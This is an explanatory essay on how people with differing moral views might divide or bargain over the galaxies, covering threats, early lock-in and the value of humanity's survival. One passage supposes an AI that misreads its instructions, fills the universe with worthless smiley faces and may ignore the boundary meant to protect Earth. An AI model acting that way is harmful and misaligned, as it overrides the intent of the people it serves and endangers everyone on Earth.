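| Use of the stars | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss everywhere | 100% | 0% |
| Rich lives everywhere | 0.2% | 100% |
| Half of each | 50.1% | 50% |
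| A life that scores 400 with Farah and 600 with Gus | 40% | 60% |
| A life that scores 800 with both | 80% | 80% |

An equal split saves each of them from losing nearly everything. But if they both judge gambles by their average result, the split is worth no more to them than a coin toss for the whole universe. They might still prefer to split, because a winner-takes-all contest gives each side a reason to fight. If Gus had a satiable view, he would have a much stronger reason to avoid the coin toss, since a tiny share would give him almost everything he wanted.

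The compromise life in the fourth row is no better than dividing the stars. If Gus took 60 per cent of them and Farah took 40 per cent, he would get the same 60 per cent of what he wanted and she would get slightly more than 40 per cent. Combining their goals helps only if the percentages of what they each want add up to more than about 100, as they do in the last row. Forethought calls such a combination a "hybrid good", and suggests beings who are both very blissful and very wise. It thinks hybrid goods are unlikely to help linear views much, because the most efficient way to satisfy each view will probably be very specific.

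Similar views can be especially hard to combine. In another of Forethought's examples, two people agree that worship matters more than anything but disagree about which god to worship, and they think nobody can worship both. Either would probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other.

The more linear views the universe is divided between, the less each gets. Some people with linear preferences might want galaxies for selfish reasons, perhaps as collector's items. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. On that guess, if one person in a thousand were an altruist, only about one in a hundred people with linear preferences would be.

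### Caring about what happens everywhere

So far, we have assumed that each person cares only about how much of the universe is used in the way they like. But many of the people who oppose filling the galaxies also care about what everyone else does.

Suppose Hugo wants only to reduce suffering, and Eli, who accepts the total view, plans to create 10¹⁵ people, of whom one per cent will be miserable. If they split the galaxies equally and Hugo leaves his half empty, Eli's half will still contain 5 × 10¹² miserable people. The split prevents only half the suffering and, by Eli's standards, wastes half the universe's potential.

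Hugo would do better to give Eli all the galaxies in return for safeguards. Suppose Eli could reduce the share of miserable people to one in a million by spending 10 per cent of the resources on prevention. Eli would then create 9 × 10¹⁴ people, of whom 9 × 10⁸ would be miserable. He would get about 90 per cent of what he wanted instead of 50 per cent, and there would be more than 5,000 times fewer miserable people than if they had split the galaxies. Tomasik recommends this kind of bargain. But Hugo might prefer to veto the whole project if he could, so his willingness to trade depends on what would happen without an agreement.

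Preservationists differ in how easy they are to satisfy. Someone who wants there to be some wild places would be happy with a few thousand untouched galaxies. Someone who values every untouched galaxy equally has a linear view, so a division gives her only a share of what she wants. But someone who thinks it is wrong to use any of them won't be satisfied by a reserve, just as a person who thinks surgeons must not kill patients for their organs wouldn't be satisfied if they did it only in other hospitals.

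People may also want to ban what others do. If a majority shared Gus's view, they might outlaw uniform bliss everywhere. They would gain little, but Farah would lose almost everything she wanted. Forethought warns that majority rule could close off some of the best futures in this way. Farah might gladly give up most of her galaxies for permission to use the rest, but she can't offer that trade in a simple vote.

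Nobody would want to get rid of all bans, since some protect victims. A rule that let each group do whatever it liked in its own galaxies would allow torture. To decide which bans to keep, people would need to agree on who counts as a victim, and they might disagree about whether digital servants who enjoy their work are victims.

### Threats

People can also use what others care about to extort resources from them. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Bob loses the resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Either way, he would probably prefer a world without Alice. In a divided universe, a group that controlled a galaxy could threaten to fill it with minds in agony.

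Even a few threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. Suppose that resources used to create misery do 99 times as much harm as the same resources would do good if used to create happiness. Then spending 1 per cent of the universe's resources on misery would cancel out all the good done with the other 99 per cent. If the harm and the good were equal for the same resources, cancelling out the good would take half of the universe's resources. Suffering-focused views therefore have the most to lose from threats, although they aren't the only ones at risk.

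Threats could matter even if nobody carried them out. People with good values might be less willing to make them, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. The technology that made promises reliable might also make threats more credible by letting people bind themselves to carry out their threats.

A law against threats would help, but Forethought isn't sure that every group would accept one or that it would last. Forethought hasn't studied the problem in depth, and there is little public research on it, partly because writing about threats may encourage them. If people could prevent threats, Forethought thinks trade would probably produce a mostly-great future on every kind of view it considers except linear ones. If a small but meaningful share of resources were used to carry out threats, it would expect a mostly-great future only on views that cap value, subtract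 the bad from the good before applying the cap, and don't give the bad much extra weight.

### Minds that can't bargain

Most of the beings affected by a division wouldn't exist when people agreed to it. Yudkowsky worried that if only 20 per cent of humanity turned out to care about kindness or fairness, the other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone do whatever they wanted with their own computing power, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. The rule wouldn't harm any of the voters, except by upsetting those who cared about the victims.

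This is one reason to be careful about an AI that grants each person their own wish. Yudkowsky thought granting individual wishes might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point. People who begin by deciding together can later choose to give everyone a separate domain. But if they start with separate domains, they have no way to change the rules for how those domains interact, so any mistake in the rules becomes permanent.

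Bargaining also favours the powerful. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting people's interests by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". Such weighting gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of how much power the vulnerable have. Existing animals can't make threats or offer anything in return, so what they get depends on what others are willing to give up for them.

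The balance of power could later reverse. Digital minds can copy themselves quickly. If eight trillion of them could vote alongside eight billion humans, humans would have about 0.1 per cent of the votes, and the digital minds could vote to take back the humans' 0.01 per cent of the resources. One remedy is to make anyone who copies themselves share their vote with the copies. Another is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans.

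The second remedy raises the question of whether it is wrong to design someone to consent to an arrangement that benefits you. Shulman and Bostrom take this worry seriously, but point out that whoever builds a digital mind may have to choose its preferences anyway. This is a fair defence of giving the mind harmless preferences. But if a mind supports a division because its creators designed it to, its support is poor evidence that the division is fair.

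### Keeping Earth and converting the rest

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose dividing the universe between life that exists now and what might replace it. They imagine a genie that will grant humanity one wish. It can do anything the laws of physics allow but can't do its own moral reasoning. If people asked only for as much welfare as possible, life on Earth might not survive.

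They propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and using the rest of the reachable universe to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should be, what kind of value to pursue beyond it, and what should happen on Earth. They credit Bostrom with a similar proposal from 2014, which would keep the Milky Way for people and use almost everything else to produce as much pleasure as possible.

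Dividing the universe is attractive mainly because neither side gives up much. Even if people kept the whole Milky Way, nearly all of the reachable universe would be left for other uses. Earth's inhabitants would lose the chance to settle distant stars, and perhaps to do some astronomy, but the rest of life could go on much as before. So far, humans have sent only five probes on paths out of the solar system. Baum and Owe also think such an agreement could help prevent a war over what to do with space, which might be catastrophic in a world with nuclear weapons.

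Setting Earth aside would also offer some protection against mistakes. If the AI misunderstood its instructions and filled the rest of the universe with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still be there. This works only if the AI leaves Earth alone, and an AI that misread one part of its instructions might also misread the part about Earth.

Some people will object that Earth should be improved like everything else, because keeping it when a better world could replace it means accepting less value. Baum and Owe have some sympathy for this, and they firmly reject favouring humans just because they are human. They still prefer to preserve Earth, but admit that they can't definitively refute the objection. Humans and the new beings might also do better living side by side. Baum and Owe doubt that Earth would survive in any meaningful sense without a boundary, though they allow that some contact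 across it might help both sides.

Other people would rather leave the cosmos alone, because they value natural processes even where nothing is alive, or because they think it is wrong to impose Earth's values on other places. Baum and Owe reply that hardly anyone would want to turn Earth into a dead planet, and that it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because destroying Earth would kill billions of people and countless animals, while leaving a dead planet alone kills nobody. Someone who accepts the neutrality view could agree that Earth is precious and still see no reason to make more of it.

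The proposal also doesn't settle Farah and Gus's disagreement about what to do beyond the boundary. For such cases, Baum and Owe suggest dividing the rest of the cosmos into slices, like a pie with Earth at the centre, and using each slice according to a different set of values. The slices needn't be equal. If explorers found inhabited planets, they could protect those as well, leaving holes in the slices.

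The AI might also discover better ways to create value after converting the nearest stars. It would then have to decide whether to replace the beings it had created there. Baum and Owe suggest leaving them alone and using the new methods only further out, so these beings would get the same protection as people on Earth.

Baum and Owe leave the sizes of the slices to future research or to the people who take part in the decision. They accept that even a unanimous agreement among those people might not be fair, because it would affect everything on Earth and throughout the reachable universe, and most of those affected could take part only through someone who claimed to represent them.

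## Would an agreed verdict be acted on, and what follows for priorities today?

A bargain over the galaxies, or a shared verdict about them, would have an effect only if the people in control of the resources acted on it. Those people, who might run a few governments or a single company, would have ordinary motives and might not do what their idealised selves would want. How likely they are to act on a bargain or verdict affects what is worth working on now.

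### Ignoring one's wiser self

Forethought expects that AI could one day work out what each person would conclude after millions of years of thought, but it doubts that most people would act on the answer. Today's politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. People may likewise let AI advisers reflect only within the limits of existing beliefs, such as a religion or the conviction that biological humans matter most.

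Others might hear the conclusion and reject it. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you could no longer justify favoring your partner over a stranger. Most people would surely buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people today would find such reflection senseless, assume it wouldn't change their views, or see the self who had done it as alien and unwelcome.

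An AI could try to explain the reasoning, but people might not be persuaded in an afternoon by an argument they would accept after a million years of reflection. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Even people who accepted the conclusion might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who sincerely believes that an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it. If moral beliefs don't have to motivate, everyone could agree that they ought to fill the galaxies with happy lives and never do it, just as many people think they should give more to charity and don't. If moral beliefs do motivate, people might prefer not to find out what is right, in case they then felt they had to do it.

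However, unlike Forethought's strongest kind of convergence, filling empty galaxies doesn't require people to want whatever is best. Someone who simply liked the thought of happy people would do it if the only alternative were to leave the galaxies empty. But there will be other options. The owner of a galaxy could fill it with shrines to himself, and people who agree that happy lives are better than emptiness may not agree that they are better than shrines.

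### Does great wealth make people generous?

There is a good argument that the shrines wouldn't take up much room. Selfish wants usually become less pressing as people satisfy them, but a wish to help others can stay strong as long as there are more people to help. So someone rich enough will get more satisfaction from helping others than from spending more on themselves.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes Forethought's essay, represents such a person's satisfaction as *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves, *y* is what they spend on others, and *f* rises more and more slowly as *x* grows. Suppose that once Iris has spent *x* units on herself, the next one is worth 1,000/*x* to her, while each unit she spends on others is worth 1. She will keep about 1,000 units, so if she has a million, she will give away 99.9 per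 cent. If she cared a thousand times less about others, she would keep about a million units, but if she had a billion, she would still give away 99.9 per cent. Forethought expects the people who make these decisions to be millions or even billions of times richer than we are.

The argument fails if a person has even one selfish want that never weakens, however much it is satisfied. If each new shrine were worth 2 to Iris, no matter how many she already had, she would never give anything away. Forethought gives other examples, such as wanting 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or wanting more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Someone might also want as many blissful copies of himself as possible, which would be entirely selfish but would fill his galaxies with happy lives.

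Forethought tests the argument against today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. If that wealth earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion annually without reducing it. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of this assumed income.

Neither figure is a direct measurement. MacAskill bases the $50 billion partly on a larger group, people with more than $30 million, who gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they give at the same rate, they give $40–50 billion. They probably reinvest most of their income. MacAskill guesses that giving makes up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend, which would make them much more generous than 6 per cent suggests. The money they reinvest may or may not go to charity later.

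Extreme wealth hasn't yet led most billionaires to give away most of their income, but the comparison doesn't show what they would do if they owned galaxies and had run out of things to buy. Forethought also notes that richer people today don't seem to give a noticeably larger share of their income, and that within rich countries they may give a smaller one. It still expects altruistic ends to get a larger share of resources in the future than they do now, though not necessarily a majority.

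Six per cent of 20 billion galaxies is 1.2 billion, which would delight someone with a satiable view if those galaxies were full of happy lives, but donors might choose something else. In *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes*, MacAskill recalls that almost none of his many conversations with very wealthy people led to significant donations, even when they said they were excited to give. An organisation he co-founded once spent a day hosting one of them and received £5,000. Those who did give often settled on a cause quickly, with little investigation. These are one fundraiser's recollections, and he also praises a couple who give on a huge scale and listen to experts. But his experience fits Forethought's suspicion that people often don't reflect even when they easily could.

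### Too late to choose

Altruists could also come to control most resources even if nobody else becomes more generous. People who care about future generations have a reason to save, and savings grow. If these savers start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent, they will own about 15 per cent after one century and 98 per cent after three.

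But patient people needn't be altruists. A dictator who expects to live for ever also has a strong reason to save. Three centuries may also be too long to wait, because the important decisions about space could come soon after somebody builds a superintelligent AI.

Whoever first controls such an AI might give it a permanent goal before anyone has reflected, or launch probes that nobody can recall. Forethought calls this *early lock-in*. Even if people later agreed completely about what to do with the galaxies, they might be unable to do it.

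Competition could have the same effect even if nobody made a bad decision. Imagine a thousand groups that each hold some galaxies and want to fill them with happy lives. If one group can seize its neighbours' galaxies by building weapons, the others have to build weapons too or disappear. Most of the matter might end up in weapons that none of the groups wanted.

People might also act on false beliefs. Forethought warns that some ideas spread easily and discourage questioning. If everyone in charge wrongly believed that a certain kind of cheap computer was conscious, they might fill the galaxies with machines that felt nothing and think they had done what humanity wanted.

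All these problems are worse if only a few people have power. One ruler might refuse to reflect, and then nobody else could make up for it. If thousands of groups had a share, some would probably use theirs well, and they could trade with the others. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what was good and do it.

### How much is survival worth?

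If those readers are right, humanity mainly needs to survive and avoid decisions it can't reverse, and it doesn't matter much which humans are in charge. If they are wrong, humanity could survive and still waste nearly everything, so an AI's values, who controlled it and how people made decisions together would matter a great deal.

The agreement that happy lives are better than emptiness gives the readers' view only limited support. It gives everyone a reason to want humanity to survive, if survival leads to happy lives. But it would still matter enormously to Farah and Gus which of them was in charge.

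Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, the chance that humanity survives this century and the share of the best feasible value it can expect to achieve if it does. A future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value counts as a failure to survive, even if humanity avoids extinction. Farah thinks a universe of rich, varied lives achieves 0.2 per cent of the possible value. If she valued it less than half as much, she would have to class it with extinction, which is odd because she would still prefer it to emptiness.

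MacAskill put the share at under 1 per cent in his book *What We Owe the Future*. He then raised his estimate to about 10 per cent because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, and lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer analysis. Since one careful person's estimate can change about tenfold, no particular figure deserves much trust.

The size of the expected share makes a large difference, though. Suppose the chance of survival is 90 per cent and the expected share, given survival, is 10 per cent. The future is then worth 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent of the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 points of value. Raising the share by 0.11 points adds about as much, because 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.1. If the expected share were 50 per cent, it would have to rise by about 0.56 points to match one more point of survival.

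| Expected share if humanity survives | Value added by one more point of survival | Increase in share that would do as much good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.011 points |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 0.11 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 0.56 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 1 point |

The more confident we are that people would agree on what matters and act on it, the more we should value survival compared with other improvements. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it does, would achieve 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. These figures are close to his own views. If the best feasible future is worth 100 points, removing all the risk to survival would add 2 points, whereas achieving that future whenever humanity survived would add 72, or 36 times as much. As *Focusing on flourishing even when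 survival is unlikely* points out, needing to survive to have a valuable future doesn't mean we should judge every action by how much it helps us survive.

The 36-fold difference measures how much value is missing, but not how easy it would be to gain. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his case. A single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or fund AI safety research, while good rules for settling space or protecting digital minds would probably need many governments to agree. But most people badly want to stay alive and rarely think about distant galaxies, so the first people to work on such rules might achieve more than the thousandth person working on pandemics.

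Rescuing humanity may also be worth less than the simple calculation suggests, because a world that needs rescuing is probably in bad shape. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19 per cent of the possible value, while the badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and would achieve 1 per cent. The average across the two worlds is 10 per cent of the possible value. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they are in the badly run world, so the future they save would achieve only 1.9 per cent of the possible value on average.

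If people's values never converge, each of us might seem to have a strong reason to seek power. Forethought considers someone who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. They might raise the value of the future, by their own standards, to a millionth of what it would be if they controlled everything. But if values converge and we expect the future to achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value, raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 also adds a millionth of that value. Forethought thinks a person could do more than that over a career. This seems optimistic, since if such efforts simply added up, 20,000 people could eliminate a 20 per cent risk. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to plan as if nobody else will ever share one's values.

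MacAskill's priority is to reach what he calls *viatopia*, a state from which society can reach a near-best future without having to know in advance what that future is. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions only after careful thought. He suggests preventing autocracy, making some commitments explicitly temporary and agreeing on rules for space. These steps would be useful whether or not people's idealised values agree, because they would give people time to find out.

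### Would survival be good?

The calculation assumes that the future is worth more than nothing. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that it is, on most views that judge outcomes by how well individuals' lives go. They first imagine humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreading to other planets and living much as they do today. This case settles very little, because in their model the result is good if they weight each being by its number of neurons, but bad if they use the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

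They put more trust in an argument about what our successors will want. Our successors will probably know more than we do and have longer to reflect, so they may come to value what we would value on reflection. If they don't, they are more likely to care about something we are indifferent to than to want exactly what we would hate. They will also have the technology to get what they want. The main danger is that they will do harm by accident, much as people built factory farms to get meat, not to make animals suffer.

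Survival also leaves the decision about space to people who may be wiser than we are. If they discovered that settling it would be bad, they could stop. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't think this option adds much value. Our successors would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to go. People like that would probably settle space humanely anyway, and those likely to do the most harm wouldn't stop. In one of their models, where the value of the future very probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to stop adds only 0.07.

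A suffering-focused critic thinks they are still too optimistic. Civilisations that last will tend to be ones that want more life, so our successors may be biased towards settling space, however long they reflect. And if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, very good futures are hard to create, whereas suffering can be terrible without any special ingredients. The critic also notes that a one-in-a-million chance of humans spreading wild animals to a million planets like Earth would add, on average, one Earth's worth of wild animals. That is as many as humans could help by ending all suffering in nature here.

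Brauner and Grosse-Holz, like Tomasik, consider whether another civilisation would settle the galaxies if humans didn't. They think its values would probably be further from ours, so pessimists should be less opposed to human survival. But if there is a 50% chance that others would settle the same galaxies, a pessimist should prefer human survival only if settlement by others would be more than twice as bad as settlement by us. The critic doubts that anyone has good evidence for this, and adds that latecomers would reach fewer galaxies.

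The agreement about happy lives can't settle this dispute, because it concerns galaxies that reliably contain happy people, and the critic expects something worse. Much depends on how much more suffering should count than happiness. MacAskill tentatively gives it four to ten times the weight. In the earlier example where one new person in a hundred was miserable, suffering had to count nearly 25 times as much as happiness before empty galaxies were better. With his weights, MacAskill should still want humanity to survive, unless he expects misery to be much more common than in that example.

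The critic strongly opposes any attempt to make extinction more likely. Such an attempt would be uncooperative towards everyone with other values, it could cause a catastrophe that left survivors in a crueller world, and the moral view behind it might be wrong. The critic would rather improve the futures in which humanity survives, which people who disagree about survival can work on together. Suppose survival is 90 per cent likely, and Eli thinks the future would be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one while Hugo thinks it would be worth −10 per cent. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.1 points of expected value for Eli and subtract 0.1 for Hugo. Safeguards against misery that made the future one point better by both their standards, if humanity survived, would add 0.9 for each of them.
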